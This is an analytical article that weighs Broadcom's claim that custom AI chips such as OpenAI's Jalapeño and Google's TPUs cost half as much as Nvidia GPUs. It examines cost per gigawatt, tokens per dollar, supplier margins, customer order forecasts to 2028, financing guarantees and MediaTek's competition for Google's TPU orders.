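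Part of the difficulty is that most AI developers write models in PyTorch, while Google built its TPU software around its own framework, JAX. To run a PyTorch model on a TPU, vLLM had to either use a separate version of the model written for JAX or translate each operation as the model ran. The translation caused many problems. Google is replacing it with TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, so developers can keep most of their existing code. Google planned to release TorchTPU as open source in mid-October.

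TorchTPU makes a model easier to run on a TPU but doesn't automatically make it fast. Engineers still have to write kernels for the most demanding operations and arrange the data to suit the systolic array. Optimising Qwen3.5 and other models for Ironwood took hundreds of hours of engineering. Meanwhile, Nvidia reports that software alone made some of its MLPerf inference results up to 1.6 times faster between the April and September rounds.

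CUDA protects Nvidia much less against the few companies that buy most of Broadcom's XPUs. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on hardware can afford a team of kernel engineers, and AI systems now do some of their work. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's kind of attention until it prepared its Jalapeño tests. SemiAnalysis says that Codex wrote those kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel team, and it concluded that Nvidia's software advantage was "potentially dead". That conclusion seems premature for companies without OpenAI's tools and engineers, but cheaper kernel writing would help every chip that competes with Nvidia.

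Access to TPUs is improving too, and Shan and colleagues now count Meta among the outside customers. But a company that builds on TPUs has fewer suppliers if it needs more capacity or wants to move, whereas nearly every large cloud company rents out Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU owner can also switch the hardware between training, inference and other work, or rent it to someone else. This flexibility matters more to a cloud company than to a laboratory that serves a few of its own models all day.

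## What a custom chip costs compared with a GPU

Ironwood's best results came more from its low hourly cost than from its speed. Tan made a much broader claim about cost on the September call. He said in his prepared remarks that customers could run frontier models on Jalapeño "at half the cost of a GPU". Later, according to Statementdog, he said the cost of XPUs in general was "less than half". He didn't say which GPU he meant, or whether he was comparing the price of a chip, the cost of equipping a data centre or the cost of producing a token, which give very different answers.

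### Revenue per gigawatt

Tan said "less than half" in reply to Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon. Rasgon had added up the XPU deployments that Tan described for fiscal 2027 and 2028 and got roughly 30 gigawatts. Broadcom forecasts $345 billion of AI revenue over those two years, or about $11.5 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon said a competitor had suggested something like $40 billion per gigawatt and asked whether the much lower figure was right for Broadcom. Tan replied "you made my point exactly", taking the gap as proof of his claim.

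But earlier in the same answer, Tan had said that 30 gigawatts was what customers would take if their sites were ready. He expected them to deploy "somewhat less" in the two years, because a data centre needs land, power and a finished building before it can use the chips. If some of the 30 gigawatts will come later, dividing two years of revenue by the full 30 understates the price of each gigawatt.

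Near the end of the call, Tan gave his own figure of $20–30 billion of Broadcom content per gigawatt. He expects it to stay there because newer chips cost more but also draw more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. At that level, $345 billion pays for 11.5 to 17 gigawatts. That is roughly 40% to 60% of the 30 gigawatts Rasgon counted, a larger gap than "somewhat less" suggests.

Statementdog's transcript has errors, so its wording needs checking. It quotes Tan as saying with confidence that Broadcom "won't ship $350 billion" of AI chips in the two years. CRN quotes him as saying "we will ship $350 billion". CRN's version must be correct, because $350 billion is the rounded sum of his two forecasts. CRN also reports his half-cost remark about Jalapeño and his explanation of the 30 gigawatts. It doesn't report "less than half" or the range of $20–30 billion, but Tan repeats the range in the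 same answer in Statementdog's transcript, so the range is unlikely to be a simple transcription error.

The competitor was presumably Nvidia. A week earlier, Kress had told analysts that Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt had grown from about $18 billion with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The table shows Broadcom's possible figures as a share of Nvidia's figures for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

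| Broadcom revenue per gigawatt | Compared with Blackwell ($25bn) | Compared with Vera Rubin ($40bn) |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5bn (Rasgon's method) | 46% | 29% |
| $20bn (bottom of Tan's range) | 80% | 50% |
| $30bn (top of Tan's range) | 120% | 75% |

XPUs cost half as much as GPUs only at the bottom of Tan's range, and only when compared with Vera Rubin. Compared with Blackwell, the generation he says Jalapeño outperforms, XPUs save little or no money.

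It's hard to say which of the two Broadcom figures is more accurate. A Jalapeño system draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt could power 800,000 chips, not counting cooling. Tan's range would then work out to $25,000 to $37,500 of Broadcom products per chip, two to three times Epoch AI's estimate of what Google pays for an Ironwood. Rasgon's method gives about $14,400. Newer memory and Broadcom's networking chips would push the price above Ironwood's, but it isn't clear by how much.

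### What the figures leave out

Nvidia's $40 billion and Broadcom's $20–30 billion cover different products. Nvidia's figure includes its CPUs, GPUs, the links inside each rack, the network between racks and the Groq accelerators for very fast inference. Huang told analysts that the vast majority of data centres will use Vera Rubin without Groq, so a typical buyer probably spends less than $40 billion with Nvidia.

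Broadcom's figure covers XPUs and networking chips but leaves out most of the server around them. In the Jalapeño system that Shan and colleagues describe, each tray of eight chips has its own host server with two AMD processors and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Sixteen of these hosts fill a separate rack, which uses about 31 of the system's 160 kilowatts. Tan acknowledged that customers have to secure this system memory too and that Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply it. The customer also pays its own chip designers and software engineers, whereas the price of a GPU already covers the work of Nvidia's.

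Neither figure includes the building, power equipment or cooling. Huang puts the total cost of a Vera Rubin data centre at about $60 billion per gigawatt. The chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles servers, gave a lower estimate of up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes $32 billion for up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. If an XPU customer spent $20 billion on equipment instead of $40 billion with Nvidia, and the other $20 billion in Huang's total stayed the same, the site would cost $40 billion, a third less than with Nvidia.

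Anthropic's financing gives a rough check on these numbers. Broadcom and its partners closed a $35 billion deal in June for one gigawatt of Ironwood. If the money covers the whole site, it equals 58% of Huang's $60 billion. If it covers only the computing equipment, it equals 88% of Nvidia's $40 billion. Financing can also include interest and reserves, so the $35 billion isn't a price, but neither comparison supports the idea that the customer pays less than half the Nvidia figure.

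A more basic problem with using revenue per gigawatt to compare costs is that it measures how much a customer spends on equipment for each unit of power, but doesn't measure how much work the equipment does. Huang estimates that general-purpose computers once brought in $3–5 billion per gigawatt. By Tan's reasoning they would be the cheapest option, even though they are very poorly suited to running language models.

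### Output per dollar

Dividing the total cost of ownership by output avoids this problem. SemiAnalysis adds the capital cost of the computing equipment to the cost of electricity and the data centre, then spreads the total over the hours the hardware runs. In their July comparison of Nvidia's generations, Ibarra and colleagues put the owner's hourly cost per GPU at $1.84 in a GB200 system, $2.36 in a GB300 system and $3.57 in a Vera Rubin system.

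The GB200 therefore costs about half as much per hour as Rubin. An accelerator at half the hourly cost makes tokens cheaper only if it produces more than half as many per hour, and the GB200 does not. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, each Rubin GPU produces nearly three times as many tokens, so they cost about a third less. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds less.

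In the comparison by Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño produced about as many tokens per dollar as Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. If Jalapeño's cost per token were half of Vera Rubin's, it would have produced twice as many, so the comparison doesn't support Tan's claim against that generation.

The same article gives another reason to doubt that Jalapeño halves the cost of a gigawatt. Jalapeño's output per megawatt was higher than Rubin's, but its output per dollar was about the same. This implies that a megawatt of Jalapeño costs more to own and run than a megawatt of Rubin, at least at the speeds where both findings hold. The difference could be small, and it depends on SemiAnalysis's cost estimates.

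Only Rubin used speculative decoding, and adding it to Jalapeño could change the result. If it doubled Jalapeño's output per dollar, Jalapeño's tokens would cost half as much as Rubin's and Tan would be right. Shan and colleagues estimate a larger gain than that, but OpenAI has yet to publish a Jalapeño result with speculative decoding, and Rubin's software will improve too.

Ironwood provides the best measured support for the half-cost claim. At 20 tokens a second per user, its tokens cost about half as much as those from the B300, which is no longer Nvidia's newest product. The saving shrank at higher speeds. The claim is therefore fair for one XPU compared with an older GPU on slow, high-volume work.

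OpenAI itself has made no such claim. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, writes that Jalapeño gives OpenAI more control over the economics of serving its models, but gives no cost figure. Friar also writes that having a credible choice of suppliers helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline" and send its orders wherever performance per dollar is best, which could save money even if Jalapeño isn't cheaper. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, a 5% discount won by the threat of switching would save $2 billion.

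### Supplier margins

Custom chips cost less partly because Broadcom takes a smaller profit margin than Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the July quarter, compared with about 67% for Broadcom's chip segment and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 50–60% for TPUs.

A supplier with a 75% margin charges four times its direct costs, and one with a 60% margin charges two and a half times. The table shows the price of an XPU relative to a GPU if both cost the same to make. It includes a 72% margin for Nvidia because Kress expects 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027 and 72–73% in the following fiscal year.

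| Broadcom's margin | XPU price if Nvidia's margin is 75% | XPU price if Nvidia's margin is 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 76% of the GPU's | 85% |
| 60% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |

Broadcom's lower margin alone could halve the price only if that margin is at the lowest estimate and Nvidia's is at its July level. If Broadcom's margin is 60%, which is more likely, the customer would save 30–37% and would have to pay for its own design work out of that. Shan and colleagues also attribute only part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margins, so the rest has to come from a better design.

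The gap in margins could narrow further. Kress blamed the fall in Nvidia's margin on memory prices, which are rising faster than the company expected. Nvidia is absorbing some of that increase for now, though its own price rises are due early in 2027. XPU buyers pay for the increase sooner because Broadcom passes it on.

### Nvidia's argument about power

Nvidia's answer to cheaper chips is that customers short of power should care more about output per watt than about hardware prices. Well before Jalapeño appeared, the company said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that energy efficiency "translates to revenues as data centers are power limited". According to Shan and colleagues, Huang went further at the Computex trade show in 2026, saying that it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture because its chips are cheaper.

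The argument is sound when power is the limit. Tan told analysts that Anthropic and OpenAI could each earn $30 billion a year from a gigawatt of computing. At that rate, a one-gigawatt GPU site would earn $150 billion over five years. If XPUs saved $20 billion on equipment but produced 13% less output per watt, and revenue fell in proportion, the lost revenue would about equal the saving. If they produced 30% less, the customer would lose $45 billion in revenue.

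Electricity is a much smaller expense. Wccftech's headline puts the bill for Foxconn's one-gigawatt site at $1.3 billion a year, or $6.5 billion over five years, compared with up to $47 billion to build and equip it. Efficiency is valuable mainly because the customer can't get more power, and less because it lowers the bill.

But Jalapeño produces more output per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell, so a customer short of power should prefer it even at the same price. Whether Jalapeño or Nvidia's Rubin is the better choice depends on the workload.

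Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that revenue per gigawatt ignores what a customer spends up front. Lockwood put that at about $10 billion for a gigawatt of Blackwell, which must be far too low if Nvidia alone receives $25 billion. A higher up-front cost makes the objection stronger. Huang said he had heard that customers now recover their investment in less than a year. But at $30 billion of revenue a year, a $60 billion site would take two years to recover its cost, even without counting electricity and staff.

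Some of the biggest buyers are also short of capital. Kress told analysts that frontier laboratories are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, although Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is limited by power and not by its budget. If Kress is right, a chip that needs less money up front could let a laboratory build more capacity, even if the chip is somewhat less efficient.

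Huang also defends the price by arguing that GPUs stay useful for longer, because they can run any kind of model and move between training and inference. Useful life affects the annual cost as much as the purchase price does. Equipment that costs $40 billion and lasts six years costs $6.7 billion a year, the same as equipment that costs $20 billion and lasts three. Jalapeño and Vera Rubin are both too new for anyone to know how long they will remain worth running.

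### Why volume matters

The fixed cost of a custom chip covers designers, software, test chips and preparation for manufacturing. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on Jalapeño. If, hypothetically, development cost $1 billion and each chip saved $10,000 compared with buying GPUs for the same work, the customer would break even at 100,000 chips. With an order of 10,000, development would add $100,000 per chip, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia earns per GPU in a GB300 system. OpenAI's planned 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 would be about a million chips, which would lower the development cost to $1,000 each.

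The customer has to pay much of this again for each generation, and OpenAI is already developing two successors to Jalapeño. The customer also has to spend the money long before it sees any saving. According to Shan and colleagues, design work on Jalapeño began in mid-2024, and most production will come at the end of 2027. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a custom chip that arrives late may have to compete with a better GPU than its designers planned for.

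Some projects also fail. If only one in two similar projects produced a usable chip, savings from the successful one would have to cover the development costs of both, and the break-even point in the example would double to 200,000 chips. High demand also doesn't guarantee a good design. Meta and Microsoft need more than enough chips to reach such volumes, yet their programmes have struggled.

Most of Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscalers can't spread the cost this way. Huang says these customers, who account for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre business, don't buy custom chips and need a complete system built by someone else. They can still share in the savings by renting or buying TPUs, since Google has already paid to develop them, but Google sets the price and doesn't have to pass on its savings.

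## Customers' orders and Broadcom's forecasts to 2028

Custom chips accounted for only about a quarter of the AI computing capacity sold in late 2025, so the claim that they are replacing GPUs depends mostly on what customers buy next. In September Tan gave analysts unusually specific forecasts for Broadcom's AI revenue: $58 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on 1 November, then about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. In June his fiscal 2027 target was $100 billion, according to the Star-Telegram.

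Broadcom can meet its 2027 forecast with less growth than the doubling in annual AI revenue suggests. It expected $21.7 billion of AI revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, and four quarters at that level would bring in $87 billion. If revenue grows at a steady rate within each year, it has to rise about 12% a quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, then about 23% a quarter to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Broadcom has recently grown faster than either rate, but 23% a quarter is much harder to sustain once quarterly revenue has passed $30 billion.

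### The plans behind the forecasts

Tan went through the customers one by one on the call. The table follows Statementdog's transcript, and each year's figures are additions, not running totals.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | Ironwood, then TPU 8i in 2027 |
| OpenAI | First systems | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW | Jalapeño and its successor |
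| Meta | 3 GW in total through 2028 | | | Three generations of MTIA |
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year | | | Successive TPU generations |
| Two unnamed customers | No figure | | | – |

Some of these plans are firmer than others. Anthropic's first gigawatt is already under way, and Google has signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom to develop and supply future TPUs and networking. For most of the 2028 figures, Tan said that Broadcom has "line of sight", a sales term for expected business that is less firm than a signed order.

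The customers' plans come to roughly 10 gigawatts in 2027 and 20 in 2028 by Rasgon's count, which Tan accepted as a measure of demand. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of those 30 gigawatts, and Anthropic alone for half. That leaves about 9 for the other four customers. If Meta takes most of its 3 gigawatts in those two years, Google and the two unnamed companies will share around 6.

Tan's forecast that Anthropic will pass Google as the largest XPU customer in 2027 is consistent with these figures. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, found the forecast puzzling because Google keeps saying it is short of computing capacity, and he asked why Google wasn't taking more chips. Tan replied at length about Anthropic and OpenAI but did not explain Google's orders.

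### GPUs at the same companies

Tan's view that his six customers generate most of the demand for AI computing looked doubtful at the end of 2025, but it may become more accurate. If Anthropic and OpenAI add 21 gigawatts of XPUs in two years, they will be among the world's largest users of computing.

Tan also said that all six customers are growing with XPUs. He gave their plans for XPUs but not for GPUs, so nobody can work out from those plans what share of any customer's computing XPUs will provide.

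OpenAI has been the most explicit about buying both custom chips and Nvidia GPUs. It said it would keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely because growing demand will require "more compute from every available source". On that reasoning, a better custom chip would add to OpenAI's GPU purchases rather than replace them, at least while computing is scarce.

Among the other named customers, Google bases some of its GPU purchases on what its cloud customers ask for. Meta designed Muse Spark for GPUs, which suggests that it expects to keep using them. Anthropic best supports Tan's argument because it relies heavily on both TPUs and Trainium, though only the TPUs come from Broadcom.

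### The 2028 forecast and Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter works out to about $430 billion a year. Broadcom forecasts just over half that amount for fiscal 2028, two years away.

If Nvidia's data-centre sales grow at the 70% that Kress expects for the next fiscal year, they will reach about $334 billion in the six months to October 2027. Broadcom expects $230 billion in the whole of the following year. Nvidia would therefore remain far ahead in dollar sales even if Broadcom met its forecast.

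Broadcom is closer to Nvidia in computing capacity than in revenue. If Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had the capacity of 2 million H100s, and Nvidia's sales that of about 5.1 million, Broadcom supplied 1.6 to 2.1 times as much capacity per dollar of AI revenue as Nvidia did per dollar of data-centre revenue. The range depends on how the two companies' quarters are matched. If that ratio held, $230 billion of Broadcom's sales would provide as much computing as $370 billion to $480 billion of Nvidia's.

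That would be close to what Nvidia sells now, but well below the annual rate of about $670 billion that Nvidia would reach in late 2027 if it grew 70%. Amazon's Trainium and the TPUs that Google develops with MediaTek would add to the custom total, and AMD's chips would add to the GPU total. Custom chips could therefore overtake GPUs in new capacity during 2028, but probably only if Broadcom meets its forecast and Nvidia's growth slows sharply. The ratio is also rough, and both companies will be selling newer chips by then.

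Broadcom's revenue forecast for 2028 is a better guide than its customers' plans, since it already allows for sites that won't be ready. Tan's customers want about 20 gigawatts that year, while Nvidia's present sales amount to 11 to 17 gigawatts a year, based on Nvidia's figures of $25–40 billion per gigawatt. Tan says each gigawatt is worth $20–30 billion, so Broadcom's forecast covers only 8 to 12 gigawatts.

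### Sites, wafers, substrates and memory

Tan said Broadcom "can ship significantly more" than it forecasts, according to CRN. His main worry is whether customers' sites will be ready, because construction takes much longer than ordering chips. Broadcom therefore reviews each customer's sites before it counts an order in its forecast.

Broadcom's sales can rise before AI computing capacity does, because the company records revenue when it delivers a chip, even if the customer doesn't switch it on until later. If data centers are finished late, XPU revenue could keep rising for some time while the chips wait in storage. Customers might then put off their next orders.

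Chip production has limits of its own. Broadcom needs three main things from outside suppliers or new factories:

- wafers, the discs of silicon on which TSMC prints processors using its most advanced processes;
- substrates, the dense layers of wiring that sit under a packaged chip and connect it to the circuit board;
- high-bandwidth memory, which every current XPU uses in large amounts.

Tan says that Broadcom has secured enough of all three for the 2027 and 2028 forecasts. The company is also preparing to make its own substrates at a factory in Singapore, where production is due to start in fiscal 2027. Broadcom's capital spending was $532 million in the August quarter, and it expected to spend $1.4 billion in the next. Part of the increase is for lasers, which send data between racks through optical fibre. Kawwas told analysts that Broadcom is more than tripling its laser capacity year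 on year because demand exceeds the industry's supply.

A customer could have a finished building and all its accelerators and still be unable to start because it can't get enough ordinary memory for its host servers. Tan said that different parts become the bottleneck at different times, and that he was glad to have only six customers to deal with.

Most of these shortages favour neither kind of chip. Nvidia needs wafers from the same company, the same type of memory and the same scarce sites. A shortage therefore slows the whole market, and the share of custom chips depends on which company reserved more of the scarce part. Power is a partial exception, because a shortage favours the chip that does the most work per watt.

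### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet earn enough to pay for such plans. In June, Broadcom set up the AI XPV platform with Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing for the two companies by the end of 2028. That is close to the roughly 22 gigawatts in their combined XPU plans for 2026 to 2028. Outside investors assess the risk and finance the equipment, and Broadcom may add a guarantee.

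The first part of the scheme raised $35 billion for Anthropic's gigawatt of Ironwood. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would require $700 billion, 95% of which would still have to be raised. Thuener expects the laboratories to draw on many sources, so XPV need not raise it all. Tan expects Anthropic to find borrowing easier once it lists its shares on a stock exchange, and said in September that it was well on its way to doing so.

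Broadcom offers investors a residual value guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors buy equipment for $30 billion and Broadcom guarantees that it will still be worth $10 billion after four years. If it then sells for $4 billion, Broadcom pays the missing $6 billion. Broadcom pays nothing if the equipment sells for at least the guaranteed amount, and the guarantee makes investors more willing to lend to a young company.

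Thuener called such guarantees "modest" and said Broadcom considers them low-risk. Jack Adair, an analyst at the research firm Melius, pointed out that Broadcom's quarterly filing put its maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, and Thuener confirmed that the figure still held. That is 83% of the $35 billion. It is also about as much as Broadcom would receive for a gigawatt of chips and networking at the top of Tan's range, so in the worst case Broadcom could lose roughly what it had received from the sale.

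The worst case is unlikely because it would require the equipment to become nearly worthless. But if demand for AI fell, a laboratory would be more likely to miss its payments just as used accelerators lost value. Ironwood is safer collateral than most custom chips because Google and several outside customers also run TPUs. Few buyers would have the software to make good use of second-hand Jalapeños.

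Goldman Sachs estimates that customers relying heavily on outside financing account for 6.3 of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027, according to 东方财富网's preview of the December results, *一图展望丨博通Q4业绩周三盘后放榜* (2026). The bank puts their share at perhaps 75% in 2028. The 2027 figure equals Anthropic's 5 gigawatts plus OpenAI's 1.3. Tan says Broadcom's other four customers can fund themselves.

If each gigawatt earned $30 billion a year, which Tan considers possible, Anthropic's 16 gigawatts would earn $480 billion a year, more than the current annual rate of sales at Nvidia's data-centre business. A laboratory also uses part of its computing to train new models, which earns nothing directly. The plans therefore depend on demand for AI services growing enormously by 2029. That growth may well happen, but it is not certain, and the forecast for 2028 depends partly on it.

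### Who chooses the chips

Arya asked how far these orders reflect Anthropic's and OpenAI's own choice of chip, and how far their landlords and funders decide for them. Both companies often rent buildings and power from cloud companies, some with ties to Nvidia.

Tan conceded that the two laboratories use other companies' clouds in the short term, but he expects them eventually to become hyperscalers, with their own data centres and chips designed for their work. He compared them to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need help getting to college. The comparison explains why Broadcom arranges financing for them, but it doesn't fully answer Arya.

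XPV may help Broadcom with this difficulty, because money raised through the platform is tied to Broadcom's chips. A laboratory that could get $35 billion for XPUs, and less or nothing for GPUs, might choose XPUs even if it thought the two were equally good. An order financed this way is therefore good evidence that XPUs will make up more of the world's computing, but weaker evidence that they perform better than GPUs. The same caution applies to GPU sales when Nvidia helps a customer with money or sites.

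### MediaTek and Google's orders

The most immediate threat to Broadcom is another designer of custom chips. In June, Tan acknowledged that Google would probably use more than one supplier, Star-Telegram reports. The Australian investment bank Macquarie took this as an admission that Broadcom was already losing part of the TPU business, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). Macquarie forecasts that Broadcom's share of revenue from Google's TPU programme will fall from 95% in 2026 to 80% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, according to TMGM's *A Critical Turning Point for the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

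Even with a falling share, Broadcom's TPU revenue would still grow between 2026 and 2028 if Google's total spending on the programme rose by more than 46%, and spending on AI hardware has been growing much faster than that. In July, after Broadcom's stock had dropped a fifth from its peak, Morgan Stanley argued that investors were worrying too much about MediaTek, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026). The long-term agreement that Tan announced in September supports that view.

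On 20 November, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys Asian electronics suppliers, wrote that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of Broadcom's TPU 8i series by about a million units. Most of the cut fell on the more expensive 8i Max, according to *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社. Kuo blamed tight supplies and limited power, and expected Google to take more of MediaTek's 8t. Broadcom's shares fell by more than 12%, according to 三立新聞網's *【美股盤前】郭明錤爆Google大砍TPU訂單！博通股價崩12%* (2026).

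At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for an Ironwood, a million chips would be worth $12 billion, about a tenth of Broadcom's forecast for fiscal 2027. The 8i Max probably costs more, so the figure could be higher. Whether Broadcom loses that revenue depends on the cause. If Google lacks the power to run the chips, Broadcom could offer its reserved wafers and memory to Anthropic, since Tan says demand exceeds what he can supply. If parts are short, Broadcom can't replace the revenue by selling to another customer, and its supply is less secure than Tan said.

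Kuo's report should be read with some caution because it is one analyst's account of a customer's private plans. But it fits the puzzle Arya raised. Google wants more computing but takes relatively few chips from Broadcom, possibly because it is getting the rest elsewhere.

A switch to MediaTek makes little difference to Toyo Keizai's argument. If Google moves $10 billion of orders from the 8i to the 8t, Broadcom's XPU revenue falls by $10 billion, but Google's spending on custom chips stays the same. If MediaTek charges less, Google can buy more of them. Marvell, which helps design Amazon's Trainium, can also gain from custom chips without Broadcom benefiting. The more this business spreads among suppliers, the less accurately Broadcom's accounts measure it, whether Broadcom's revenue rises or falls.

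Orders that customers move to Nvidia would be a different matter, as would orders they cancel because they need less computing. There is some sign that investors fear such cancellations. 钛媒体's *博通 AVGO*, a July analysis, attributed part of the fall in Broadcom's shares to news that Meta was selling computing capacity. Selling capacity can mean that a company bought too much, but it can also be a new line of business, as cloud computing once was for Amazon.

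### The results due on 9 December

Broadcom plans to report its results for the quarter to 1 November after US markets close on 9 December 2026. Goldman Sachs cut its share price target to $460 on 19 November, a day before Kuo's report, but still expected the results and the next quarter's forecast to be slightly above market expectations. The bank thought investors would care more about Broadcom's confidence in its 2027 forecast, the readiness of customers' sites for 2028 and new competition from MediaTek and others, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜高盛：降博通目标价至460美元，料末财季业绩及指引将略胜预期* (2026).

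The revenue figure will show whether Broadcom reached $21.7 billion in AI sales, and Tan's remarks may show whether the 8i has reached high volume and Meta's chip has begun to ship. Neither can reveal much about a cut in Google's 2027 shipments. Thuener said in September that Broadcom does not plan to update its long-range forecasts every quarter, so if Tan says nothing new about the $115 billion, that will not confirm it. A new figure for Google, in dollars or gigawatts, would be more informative, because Google is the one large customer for which Tan has given no precise plan.
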